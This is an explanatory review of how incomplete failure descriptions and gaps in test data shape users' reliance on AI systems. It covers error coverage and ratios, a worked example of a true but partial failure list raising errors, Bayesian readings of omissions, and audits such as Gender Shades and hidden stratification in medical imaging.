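# How incomplete failure descriptions and dataset gaps shape user reliance on AI models

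## What reliance means and how users learn where an AI system fails

People who use artificial intelligence (AI) systems decide, task by task, whether to act on the output, based largely on where they believe the system fails. Those beliefs come from incomplete sources. Suppose a shopkeeper has watched a chatbot explain a tax rule and work through a page of statistics without a mistake. She uploads a photograph of a shelf and asks how many mugs are on it. Some mugs are partly hidden behind others, so the chatbot's count is off by one, and she uses that count to reorder stock. The list of the chatbot's known weaknesses she had read beforehand did not mention counting objects in pictures.

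Current models still fail at some tasks that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can solve, such as counting the coffee mugs with no steam rising from them. Accuracy on a single try ranged from 97.8% for the best model to 68.7% for the weakest. The researchers kept only prompts that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed, so these figures don't estimate error rates in everyday use. Across 19 kinds of task, those that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64). Models almost always solved the logical deductions on which people did worst, but counting objects, which people found easy, was among the tasks on which models were least accurate. Users who judge difficulty by human standards will therefore expect errors on the wrong tasks.

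*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) describes an older form of the shopkeeper's inference. People see large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write poems and answer intricate questions, and assume they won't fail at simple arithmetic. The best current models seldom fail at it, but the inference is no safer when the simple task is counting mugs.

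### Reliance and its two errors

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output or choosing to use the system for a task. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this behavior from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone may distrust a system and still use its answer because a deadline is close.

Over-reliance means relying on a system when it is wrong or worse than the alternative. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole, despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Under-reliance means rejecting or avoiding a system when it is right or better than the alternative. For example, a doctor might dismiss a correct AI diagnosis because the system misjudged an earlier patient. Researchers call a general tendency to ignore accurate machine advice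 "algorithm aversion".

The goal is appropriate reliance, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) takes to mean telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. Good results alone do not show that a person can do this, because someone who accepts every answer from a system that is right 95% of the time will score 95% without evaluating any of the answers.

A user needs some grasp of the system's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduces this notion and defines it as a function. For each input *x* and the model's output *h(x)*, the function's value is "true" if the output is correct and "false" if it is not. A user's mental model is their own version of that function, a set of beliefs about which inputs the system will get right.

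Their example is a program that advises a doctor on whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient scheme. The program errs for older patients with high blood pressure and for younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor with the inaccurate mental model that it errs for all older patients will under-rely on it by overriding good advice about older patients with normal blood pressure, and over-rely on it by accepting bad advice about younger patients with low blood pressure.

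The doctor and the program may also have different information. Bansal and colleagues mention that a doctor may know whether a patient takes the prescribed medicine, which the electronic record may not contain, while the program may have newer test results. Two patients can then look alike to the doctor although the program is right about one and wrong about the other. Current language models can also fail on one prompt and succeed on a very similar one. Kelly and colleagues wrote their prompts in families of four close variants. For each of the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one variant, and the model solved the other three on every try. A description such as "often wrong when counting overlapping objects" may therefore be accurate but still a poor guide to whether the model will be right about the next photograph.

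### Why low trust everywhere is no cure

Users who cannot see the boundary could avoid the AI's mistakes by distrusting everything it says, but they would also lose the benefit of its correct advice. In a game that Bansal and colleagues ran, a player who accepted the AI's advice gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. A player who rejected it got the correct answer by pressing a button and neither gained nor lost, so a player who always rejected the advice would earn nothing.

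If an AI is right in 90 rounds out of 100, a player who always accepts its answers earns $3.60 and loses $1.60, for a net $2.00. A player who always rejects them earns nothing, and one who accepts only the right answers earns $3.60. If the AI is right in only 70 rounds, accepting everything loses $2.00. Rejecting everything is then the better of the two blanket policies, but it still gives up the $2.80 that a player who knew the error boundary would earn. General distrust can be sensible when mistakes are expensive, but it replaces over-reliance with under-reliance.

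*Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems* (Dorsch and Moll, 2024) uses "trust calibration" to cover both how far a person follows the system when it is accurate and how far they depart from it when it is not. An intervention that improves only the second, by making people reject more of the system's outputs whether right or wrong, has not taught them where the system fails.

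### Gaps in training data and in evaluation data

A language model learns by guessing the next word in a great many sentences, which are its training data, and its guesses improve with more sentences. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) applies this method on a small scale by training a language model to imitate solutions to a sliding-tile puzzle. Bhatia writes each solution as a string of symbols, so predicting the next symbol amounts to choosing the next move.

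Evaluation data are examples with known answers that researchers use to measure how often the finished model is right. They have to be separate from the examples the model learned from, because a score on those may overstate its performance, as Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. A slice is a subset of examples in a dataset that share a feature. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, give the example of images with low exposure.

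A training gap is a shortage of some kind of input in the training data, and it can cause a failure. For example, a speech recogniser trained on few recordings of an accent may mishear people who speak with it. Cabrera and colleagues list accents among the data that developers find hard to get, and give this difficulty as one reason to tell users about a failure before developers can fix it. Another reason is that fixing one fault in a model can create others.

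An evaluation gap is a shortage in the evaluation data. It hides existing errors rather than causing new ones. Suppose a test set has 1,000 recordings, 20 of them in the accent, and the recogniser gets half of those 20 wrong and 5% of the rest. It makes 59 errors, so its accuracy is 94.1%. If the test set had no recordings in the accent, its accuracy would be 95%. Readers could not tell from either figure that the recogniser gets half of the recordings in the accent wrong.

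The two gaps need not occur together. A test set with plenty of accented speech will expose a failure caused by too little of it in the training data. A failure with some other cause may still go unseen. Kelly and colleagues attribute about 8% of wrong answers to models answering the familiar version of a question instead of the one asked, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a well-known riddle after its key condition had changed. A shortage of riddles in the training data does not obviously explain that failure, and a test set of unaltered riddles would miss it.

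Scoring can also hide failures, even when a test includes the right inputs. The best model in Kelly and colleagues' test scored 97.8% on single tries, but 92.4% when it had to answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each.

### Four stages from failure to user

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. Some push users to weigh the evidence for each answer themselves, and others try to improve users' understanding of the system and its reliability. Teaching people a model's failures belongs to the second group. Stringham and colleagues divide this teaching process into four stages and credit Mozannar and colleagues with the first complete version.

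Researchers first run a model on a dataset and separate the examples it answered correctly from those it got wrong. This step can miss a failure if the dataset lacks the kind of input that causes it.

Researchers then look for what the wrong cases have in common, usually with software, and write a failure description, such as "linear equations in one variable". Stringham and colleagues judge a description by the share of the model's errors it covers and by the ratio of wrong to right answers among the inputs that fit it. The wording can obscure the real pattern. For example, "complex problem solving" might cover many of the errors, but also many questions that the model answers well.

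The description then becomes advice, in this case not to use the model for linear equations in one variable, and users practise applying it to sample questions. They may forget the advice or fail to notice that it applies, since a question about the price of train tickets can be a linear equation without looking like one. The advice can also be to use the AI more. Mozannar and colleagues record when people who have had no teaching choose to use the AI, then search for groups of examples on which those choices were mistaken, including groups where people used it too little.

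Finally, researchers measure the effect, and a poor choice of measure can hide a real gain. Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, the accuracy of the final decisions people make with AI help, and found that teaching improved it in one of two tasks. Stringham and colleagues argue for measuring failure prediction, a user's ability to predict whether the system will get an input right. The two measures can give different results for the same person. For example, a user who has learned where the model fails may rightly decline its help with an equation but still give a wrong answer because they can't solve it themselves.

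### Warnings and experience

Users also form beliefs without any failure descriptions. One source is a general warning, such as a note under the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes, or a figure for overall accuracy. In the experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, participants who worked with an AI learned at the start that it was 90% accurate. A figure like that can set a general level of trust, because users know to expect about ten wrong answers in a hundred. But it doesn't show the error boundary, so they can't predict which answers will be wrong.

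Users also learn where an AI system fails from their own experience. Bansal and colleagues ran a game in which players judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. For one player, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She accepted bad advice on a small red circle, lost money, and learned to override Marvin on small red circles. She then lost money on small blue ones, learned to override Marvin on those too, and made another mistake on a red one. It took her about 45 rounds to work out that colour was irrelevant.

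Players improved with practice as long as all of Marvin's errors fell inside one such group, even if Marvin was sometimes right about objects in that group. When Marvin erred on 85% of the objects inside the group and 15% of those outside it, the share of players who chose correctly stayed close to half.

Learning where the AI fails was easier in the game than in ordinary use, because every round ended with feedback on the player's choice. The shopkeeper finds out that her count was wrong only if she goes back to the shelf. Bansal and colleagues also generated the rule for defects at random, so players could not check Marvin by inspecting the object themselves. Chatbot users, unlike the players, choose their own questions, so someone who asks only for explanations may see hundreds of good answers and learn nothing about how well the system counts.

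### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical model can predict how a partial list of failures affects a user's decisions if it assumes how the user treats inputs that no description mentions. Experiments are needed to test whether real users treat them that way. Audits count what a dataset contains and lacks, but they do not involve users, and the absence of some kind of input does not prove that an AI model fails on it. Tests of the methods that write failure descriptions usually need known failures to check the descriptions against. Stringham and colleagues, for example, used school subjects and curriculum standards with high error rates as the known failures. Such a test can show that a method misses known failures, but it cannot count the unknown ones.

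Experiments with people give the best evidence of cause because participants are randomly assigned to receive the information, but the conditions are artificial. Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 online workers and drew 10 of each participant's 30 items from groups on which the AI did badly. The AI was also simulated, as Mozannar and colleagues note. A professional who encounters a failure once a month has far fewer chances to use a description of it and far more time to forget it.

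Records from outside the laboratory show real consequences of reliance on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues mention a court brief in which lawyers cited six cases that a language model had invented, and they searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, for signs of over-reliance. Such collections cannot show how often over-reliance happens, because nobody files a report when things go well. They also miss most under-reliance, since a doctor who ignores an AI system's correct diagnosis, for example, is seldom recorded as an AI incident. Surveys can reach people who avoid AI systems altogether, but people's accounts of their own reliance may not match what they do.

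## Theory: what a partial list of failures does to a user's decisions

A list of failure descriptions is partial if the AI system also errs on inputs that no description fits. Its value to a user depends partly on which inputs it describes and partly on what the user does with the rest. We can calculate how many of the system's errors occur on the described inputs, and how much less careful the user can become with the rest before the list does more harm than good.

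### Error coverage and error ratio

Both of the measures that Stringham and colleagues use to judge a failure description can be written as formulas. Let *W* be the examples in a dataset that the model got wrong, *C* those it got right, and *G* those that fit the description. Then:

error coverage = (examples in both *G* and *W*) ÷ (examples in *W*)

error ratio = (examples in both *G* and *W*) ÷ (examples in both *G* and *C*)

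One sentence in their paper swaps the labels of the right and wrong subsets, but the formulas are consistent.

Error coverage runs from 0 to 1. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones, so it has no upper limit. It is easy to mistake for an error rate, but a ratio of 0.33 means an error rate of about one in four, and a ratio of 0.5 means one in three.

Widening a description can only add examples to *G*, so error coverage rises or stays the same. But the added examples usually include many correct answers, and if their error ratio is lower than the group's was, the group's error ratio falls. A description that fits everything has an error coverage of 100% and the same error ratio as the whole dataset. A description like "complex problem solving" comes close to this, and a user who followed it would lose much of the model's help. With a very narrow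 description, almost all the examples it fits may be errors, but it covers only a handful of them.

Someone has to choose a minimum ratio, and any choice keeps some real weaknesses off the list. Stringham and colleagues chose 0.5 for their own analysis, but they note that even 0.33 may deserve a warning in medical diagnosis. The method of Mozannar and colleagues has further filters. In their tests, each group had to make up at least 1% of the dataset and improve results by a minimum amount. In a dataset of 1,000 questions, a weakness that affects nine of them falls below the size limit.

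### The fall-back rule

Mozannar and colleagues build their list one group at a time, choosing each group for how much it would improve on the user's current decisions. This requires a rule for what a taught user will do with any input. Under this rule, if an input falls in a taught group, the user follows the advice for that group, or the majority of the advice if several groups overlap. Otherwise, the user does what they would have done without any teaching.

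To record those habits, the researchers counted each time an untaught user pressed a "Use AI" button as relying on the AI. They started with 25 such users for the task of spotting traffic lights in blurred photographs. In tests of the method without participants, they assumed a user who relies on the AI at random, half of the time.

The rule is an assumption about people. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, based an earlier version on cognitive science research which suggests that people decide by recalling similar past cases. In that version, users apply each taught example to inputs that resemble it and follow their prior habits on everything else. They suggest that users may habitually hand a decision to the AI whenever their own chance of error is above some threshold, which could be the AI's error rate.

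That candidate is hard to reconcile with the fall-back rule. If users set their threshold by the AI's error rate, anything that changes their estimate of that rate will change what they do with unlisted inputs. A list of failures is likely to change the estimate, because the error rate is lower on the inputs that remain once the worst groups are excluded. Experiments are needed to establish how people extend what they know of a model to other inputs (researchers call this the human generalization function).

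### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI system makes 150 errors on a test set of 1,000 questions. Users ask it 2,000 questions of their own. Of these, 1,800 have the same mix of kinds as the test set, and 200 are of a kind, C, that the test set lacks. The AI gets half of the C questions wrong.

| Kind of question | Test questions | Test errors | Error ratio in test | Users' questions | Users' errors |
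|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 1.50 | 180 | 108 |
| B | 150 | 45 | 0.43 | 270 | 81 |
| Rest | 750 | 45 | 0.06 | 1,350 | 81 |
| C | 0 | 0 | none | 200 | 100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 0.18 | 2,000 | 370 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, only A goes on the list. A accounts for 40% of the errors in the test set (60 of 150) but only 29% of the errors users meet (108 of 370). The description of A is still accurate, but it covers a smaller share because users also meet 100 errors on C. C has an error ratio of 1, well above the cut-off and more than twice that of B, so it would have made the list if the test set had contained enough C questions.

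As long as the users' other questions match the test set, real coverage equals apparent coverage multiplied by the share of users' errors that fall on kinds of question the test set contains. Here that share is 270 out of 370, or 73%, so real coverage is 73% of 40%, or 29%. The test set alone is not enough to estimate this share.

Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 adds B to the list. Apparent coverage rises to 70% and real coverage to 51%. Users who don't use the AI for either kind of question avoid 189 errors but give up 261 right answers.

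That exchange helps users only if they would do better alone than the AI does. The AI is right about 40% of A questions and 70% of B questions. Suppose a user would get 60% of either kind right unaided. Across the 2,000 questions, avoiding the AI on A gains this user 36 right answers, and avoiding it on B loses 27. The description of B is true, but following it leads this user to under-rely on the AI and get fewer answers right.

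### How a true list can let more errors through

Suppose a user has been checking a random half of the AI's answers, and that checking catches every error. Half of the 370 errors, or 185, get through. The user then reads a list that names only A and stops using the AI for A questions. Under the fall-back rule, the user keeps checking half of the other answers, and 131 errors get through.

Suppose instead that the user finds the list reassuring and checks only a quarter of the other answers. Three quarters of the 262 errors outside A, or about 197, then get through. That is about 12 more than before, even though everything on the list is true and the user has followed it exactly.

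To derive the general condition, let *E* be the number of errors among the answers to the user's questions, and *c* the list's coverage of those errors. Let *u*₀ be the share of answers the user left unchecked before reading the list, and *u*₁ the share of answers to unlisted inputs the user left unchecked afterwards.

errors that get through before = *u*₀ × *E*

errors that get through after = *u*₁ × (1 − *c*) × *E*

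The list does harm when the second number is larger than the first. This happens when the unchecked share of unlisted inputs grows by a factor (*u*₁ ÷ *u*₀) greater than 1 ÷ (1 − *c*), where *c* is error coverage. In the example, the limit is 370 ÷ 262, or 1.41, and the unchecked share grew by a factor of 1.5. The user could have cut checking to 30% and still let through slightly fewer errors than without the list. If checking misses some errors, the condition still holds with *u*₀ and *u*₁ as the shares of errors that escape.

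This condition depends on the real coverage, which the test set overstates. Researchers who used the apparent coverage of 40% would put the limit at 1.67 and conclude that a factor of 1.5 was safe. A trial with questions from the test set would seem to confirm this, because the number of errors getting through would fall from 75 to about 68. But on the questions users actually ask, the same behaviour raises the number from 185 to 197.

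When a list covers few of a model's errors, users can't reduce their checking much before they are worse off. Stringham and colleagues sorted school mathematics problems by curriculum standard. For GPT-4o, a model from 2024, one standard passed their cut-off, and it accounted for 11.2% of the model's errors. For a list with only that entry, the limit is 1.13, so a user who used to leave half of the answers unchecked would be worse off if that share rose above about 56%. For the older GPT-3.5-turbo, five standards covered 37.6% of the errors, so the limit is 1.60.

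A partial list cannot harm people in this way if they never check answers, because they have no checking to give up. Stringham and colleagues define the aim of teaching for what they call the worst case, in which people would use the model if they were not taught. If those people also accept its answers unchecked, a true list can only reduce the number of errors that get through. The users at risk are the careful ones, and in the example the list can harm only those who were already checking more than 29% of the answers.

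The work saved may still justify the extra errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes judging AI assistance by how bad an error must be before the time saved stops being worth it. The user in the example makes 545 fewer checks and lets through 11.5 more errors, or one extra error for every 47 checks saved. If fixing an error takes less work than 47 checks, the trade is worthwhile, leaving aside the 180 A questions that the user now has to answer alone.

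### Why a reasonable user might check less

The drop from checking half of the answers to a quarter was an assumption, but Lijo's model gives a reason to expect a similar drop. In this model, a worker searches an AI draft for an error, and the chance of missing an existing error shrinks exponentially with search time. The worker stops when further searching would take more time than it is likely to save.

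A worker who expects the AI to err often will spend longer looking for errors. The share of errors that escape is *t* ÷ *b*, where *b* is the error rate the worker expects and *t* is the rate below which checking isn't worth the time. A worker who expects half the true error rate, but still checks, therefore misses twice as many errors as one who expects the true rate.

In the example, the error rate is 15% on the whole test set and 10% without the A questions (90 errors in 900 questions). If the user's belief *b* drops from 15% to 10%, it falls by a factor of 1.5, and the share of errors that escape rises by the same factor. If half of the errors escaped before, three quarters escape now, as in the example.

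The user has taken correct figures from the test set and adjusted their effort sensibly, but has no way to know that C raises the real error rate on unlisted questions to 14.4%. Without the C questions, the same adjustment would have reduced the errors that get through from 135 to about 122, so the harm in this example comes from the gap in the dataset.

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. When told that the drafts contained errors a tenth as often as they did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. However, it tended to check everything or nothing, which doesn't fit the smooth adjustment in the model.

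In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who decide both whether to delegate a task to AI and how carefully to check the result. They also find abrupt changes. A small difference in a worker's skill at checking can change the best choice from doing the task by hand to delegating all of it. In their illustration, the AI succeeds 65% of the time. If workers believe it succeeds 70% of the time, more of them delegate when they shouldn't, and AI worsens the output of a wider range of workers. If they believe it succeeds 60% of the time, more of them work by hand, which prevents some of the losses but also forgoes some of the gains. A list that names only A could shift a user's belief by the same five points, because accuracy on the test set is 85% overall and 90% outside A.

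True information can also do harm when all of the user's beliefs are correct. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study people who receive advice from an AI and then decide how much effort to put into their own investigation. They prove that if the person reasons correctly, advice never lowers the average quality of the final decisions when there are only two possibilities, such as an answer being right or wrong, but it can when there are three.

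In their example, 10% of patients are severe cases who benefit greatly from a treatment, 30% are low-risk cases who benefit a little, and 60% have a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor runs tests, and the treatment decisions are worth 0.364 on average, not counting the cost of testing. An AI then identifies the severe cases perfectly. The doctor treats those patients and neither tests nor treats the rest, because treating them would do harm on average and testing them is no longer worth the cost. The average value falls 17.6%, to 0.300, because the doctor no longer finds the low-risk patients who would have benefited. The doctor is still better off overall, because the savings on testing outweigh this loss.

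The advice in that example is about patients, not the AI's weaknesses. But a failure list could have a similar effect if dealing with the most alarming inputs removes the reason to look into the rest.

### When it is reasonable to read silence as safety

The more complete a user believes a list of failures to be, the less they should worry about inputs it doesn't mention. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some arguments from a lack of evidence are legitimate, although philosophers have traditionally treated them as fallacies. They argue that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, give the example of a railway timetable. If Oxford isn't on it, a passenger can be confident that the train doesn't stop there, because timetables list every stop.

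The same reasoning applies to a list of failures. Let *p* be the probability, before reading the list, that the AI is unreliable on some kind of input. Let *k* be the chance that the list would include this weakness if it existed, and assume that the list contains no false entries. If the weakness is not on the list, Bayes' rule gives its new probability:

*p* × (1 − *k*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *k*)

Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance (*p*) that a model has a particular weakness, then sees that the list doesn't mention it. If the user expects the list to include 90% of weaknesses (*k*), the probability falls to 4%. It falls to 18% if *k* is 50%, and stays at 30% if *k* is zero. So any confidence in the list's completeness justifies some reassurance.

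*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reaches a similar conclusion about fact-checkers' warnings on false news headlines. In its model, a reader who follows Bayes' rule gives more credence to headlines without a warning, because fact-checkers may have looked at them and found nothing wrong. Whether users of AI systems actually treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety is an empirical question.

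The weak premise is the value of *k*. Users need it for the particular input in front of them, but they usually know only how complete the list is as a whole. For C questions *k* is zero because the test set had none, so C would be missing from the list whether the AI was good or bad at it. Young, Madsen and Yousefi (2023), in *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, explain that a lack of evidence should leave a belief unchanged when that lack is equally likely whether the belief is true or false. A user who applies the whole list's *k* of 90% to a C question will put the risk of a weakness at 4% when it should have stayed at 30%.

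*When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) examines how language models reason about missing information, but its rule applies equally to people. A record justifies the answer "no" only if it is complete and its scope includes the question. For example, a full index of the papers in a conference's main track cannot show that no paper in any track had a certain title. In the same way, a complete list of a chatbot's weaknesses on exam questions would be no evidence about whether it can count mugs in a photograph.

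Even a weakness that the dataset covers reaches the list only if the software finds the pattern, somebody describes it recognisably, and it passes the cut-offs. If each step keeps 80% of the weaknesses that reach it, the list will contain about half of them. In the worked example, B is missing from the shorter list although the test set contained 45 errors of that kind.

The meaning of an omission also depends on who wrote the document and what they wanted to achieve. Harris and colleagues asked students to rate an applicant for a mathematics degree. Ratings fell when his mathematics teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. The same words from a tutor who rarely met him had no reliable effect. A teacher would know whether he was good at mathematics and would want to say so if he was, so leaving it out was a bad sign.

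A company that sells an AI system has an incentive to advertise its strengths, so if its advertising never mentions photographs, users may have reason to doubt that the system handles them well. The company also has an incentive to leave out weaknesses. If its list of weaknesses doesn't mention photographs, that is weaker evidence that the system is safe to use on them than the same omission by an independent tester with the same data.

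In Pennycook and colleagues' model, the extra credence for unmarked headlines disappears if fact-checkers also label the true headlines they have verified, because readers then know that an unmarked headline is unchecked. An AI developer could similarly publish the kinds of input on which its system did well in testing alongside those on which it failed. Users could then see that C is on neither list and keep checking the answers to C questions, provided they can recognise such questions.

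Without that information, users have to guess how complete a list is. Lijo's model suggests that it is better to overestimate an AI's error rate than to underestimate it. The combined loss from time spent checking and errors that get through is almost five times as large when users believe the error rate is a tenth of its true value as when they believe it is ten times its true value.

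## Dataset audits: which failures the data leaves out

In the worked example, the test set contained no C questions, so nobody could have learned from it that the AI was bad at them. Auditors of real datasets have found this fault and three others. A kind of input may be too rare to affect the score, not labelled as a group, or graded wrongly. Each fault would give users a different false belief, but this is an inference, because audits don't observe users.

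### Groups too small to move the average

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that classified faces in photographs as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test face-analysis software. One, the US government benchmark IJB-A, was meant to be geographically diverse, but 79.6% of its 500 people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. In the other, Adience, 86.2% had lighter skin.

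Buolamwini and Gebru then built their own test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. On this set, the three products were between 87.9% and 93.7% accurate overall, but their error rates differed widely between groups.

| Group | Share of IJB-A | Share of new test set | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
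| Darker-skinned women | 4.4% | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 16.0% | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 20.2% | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 59.4% | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

The overall score depends on who is in the test set, as with the speech recogniser and the accent. Microsoft's software was wrong about 6.3% of people in the new set. If its error rate for each group stayed the same, it would be wrong about only 2.2% of people in a set with IJB-A's mix. A darker-skinned woman who read the 2.2% figure would expect about one error in 45 for people like her, when the real rate was one in five. This is the false belief that comes from rarity, in which users assume the average applies to them.

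Reporting a separate score for each group would not have solved the problem in IJB-A, because 4.4% of 500 is only 22 women. If the software got five of them wrong, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 43%. Benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, seldom include such ranges. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

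Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether poor photographs explained the errors, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. They repeated the analysis on only the South African portraits, which were comparable in quality to the European ones, and found the same pattern. Every error Microsoft's software made on these portraits was on a darker-skinned woman. The companies had not disclosed their training data, so the audit could not establish whether gaps in that data caused the errors.

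*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar problem in a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The program caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the test set. A radiologist then sorted the fractures by location and appearance, which showed that the program had caught 91.1% of the 81 fractures of one uncommon type and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. These rates imply that it missed about 12 fractures in all, about seven of them of the uncommon type, which made up only 13% of the cases. Rarity may not be the only cause, because subtle fractures are also harder to see.

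The researchers point out that serious diseases tend to be rarer than mild ones. An average may therefore give doctors the least information about the patients whom a missed diagnosis would harm most.

### Groups that nobody labelled

Even a fairly large group can go unnoticed if the dataset has no label for it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this "hidden stratification". Their clearest example comes from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its labels recorded whether the patient had a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), but not whether doctors had already treated it. The usual treatment, a tube called a chest drain, is visible on the X-ray.

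A radiologist reviewing one program's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether it had a drain, and 80% did. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the program scores a random image with the condition higher than a random image without it, where guessing would give 0.5. The program's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without.

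The program was apparently using the drain as a clue, but patients with a drain have already been diagnosed. Untreated patients are in more danger and have more to gain from detection. A doctor who knew only the overall figure would believe the program worked equally well for both groups and would rely on it too much for untreated patients.

*AI without representation is just inequity at scale* explains another reason AUC can hide differences between groups. AUC summarises performance over every possible cut-off for a positive result, but a hospital has to choose one. At that cut-off, the program may miss far more disease in one group of patients than in another.

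Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compare three ways to find hidden subgroups. Experts can decide in advance which subgroups to label, but they will leave out any they don't think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the errors but may overlook a rare subgroup. Software can group similar cases automatically, although a person still has to work out what the cases in each group have in common.

In medicine, evaluators usually divide test data by attributes that are already recorded. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* stresses that evaluators cannot test a subgroup without data that identify its members. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), dividing the data this way misses failures that depend on image properties absent from clinical records. *Beyond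 Metadata* (2026) says that the attributes available to developers may not match the failures that matter in the clinic.

*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* shows how much the choice of attributes matters. The study tested programs that classify suspicious areas in mammograms, accounting for overlap between groups of patients. Neither race nor breast density was significantly associated with missed abnormalities, although density did affect false alarms. The programs were more likely to miss an abnormality when the image showed architectural distortion, a disturbance in the normal pattern of the tissue. A radiologist who saw results only by race and density could conclude that misses were spread evenly, and would have no reason to take extra care with distorted tissue.

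### Errors made with high confidence

Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* describes a common safeguard in which a person checks a model's output only when the model's confidence is low, for example about whether a photograph shows a cat. This safeguard depends on models being less confident when they are wrong, so it misses "unknown unknowns", which are inputs that a model gets wrong with high confidence.

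IBM's face software gave a confidence score with each answer. Buolamwini and Gebru report that its scores for darker-skinned women ranged from roughly 0.75 to 1, although it misclassified about a third of these women. A user who treated a score of 0.75 as a 75% chance of being right would have trusted those answers too much.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, attribute a model's confident errors mainly to a mismatch between its training data and the cases it later encounters. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues give the example of a system that calls any dog in the snow a wolf. If most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, it could label a husky on a ski slope a wolf with high confidence.

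Since the model's confidence does not reveal its errors, Lakkaraju and colleagues use an "oracle", a source of correct answers such as a human expert. Expert time is expensive, so their method sorts inputs into clusters, asks the oracle about some of the inputs, and uses the answers to decide which clusters to search next.

In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to submit inputs that a model would get wrong, with bigger rewards for worse failures. Many of the errors the workers found belonged to systematic blind spots. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to warn users, because a failure description can cover a blind spot but not unrelated mistakes.

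The clustering method can find errors only among the inputs it searches. Workers in a contest can supply kinds of input that no existing dataset contains, but only those they think of.

### Kinds of input that benchmarks leave out

A benchmark's name may suggest that the benchmark covers more than it does. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) points out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haikus. A user who sees a high poetry score may then believe that the model was tested on haikus and did well. In the terms of the worked example, haikus are a C question.

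Some of these gaps come from how researchers collect their questions. Bean and colleagues found that at least 27% of benchmarks relied partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever material is easy to get. They give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't show how a model handles harder arithmetic. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These shares are approximate, because pairs of reviewers assessing the same paper agreed only moderately.

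In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how each benchmark ranked the models. Two benchmarks for social bias should produce similar rankings, but the rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a well-known bias benchmark, were closer to those on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only result on bias, so readers may believe that a model has passed a test for bias when its score mostly reflects how well it reasons.

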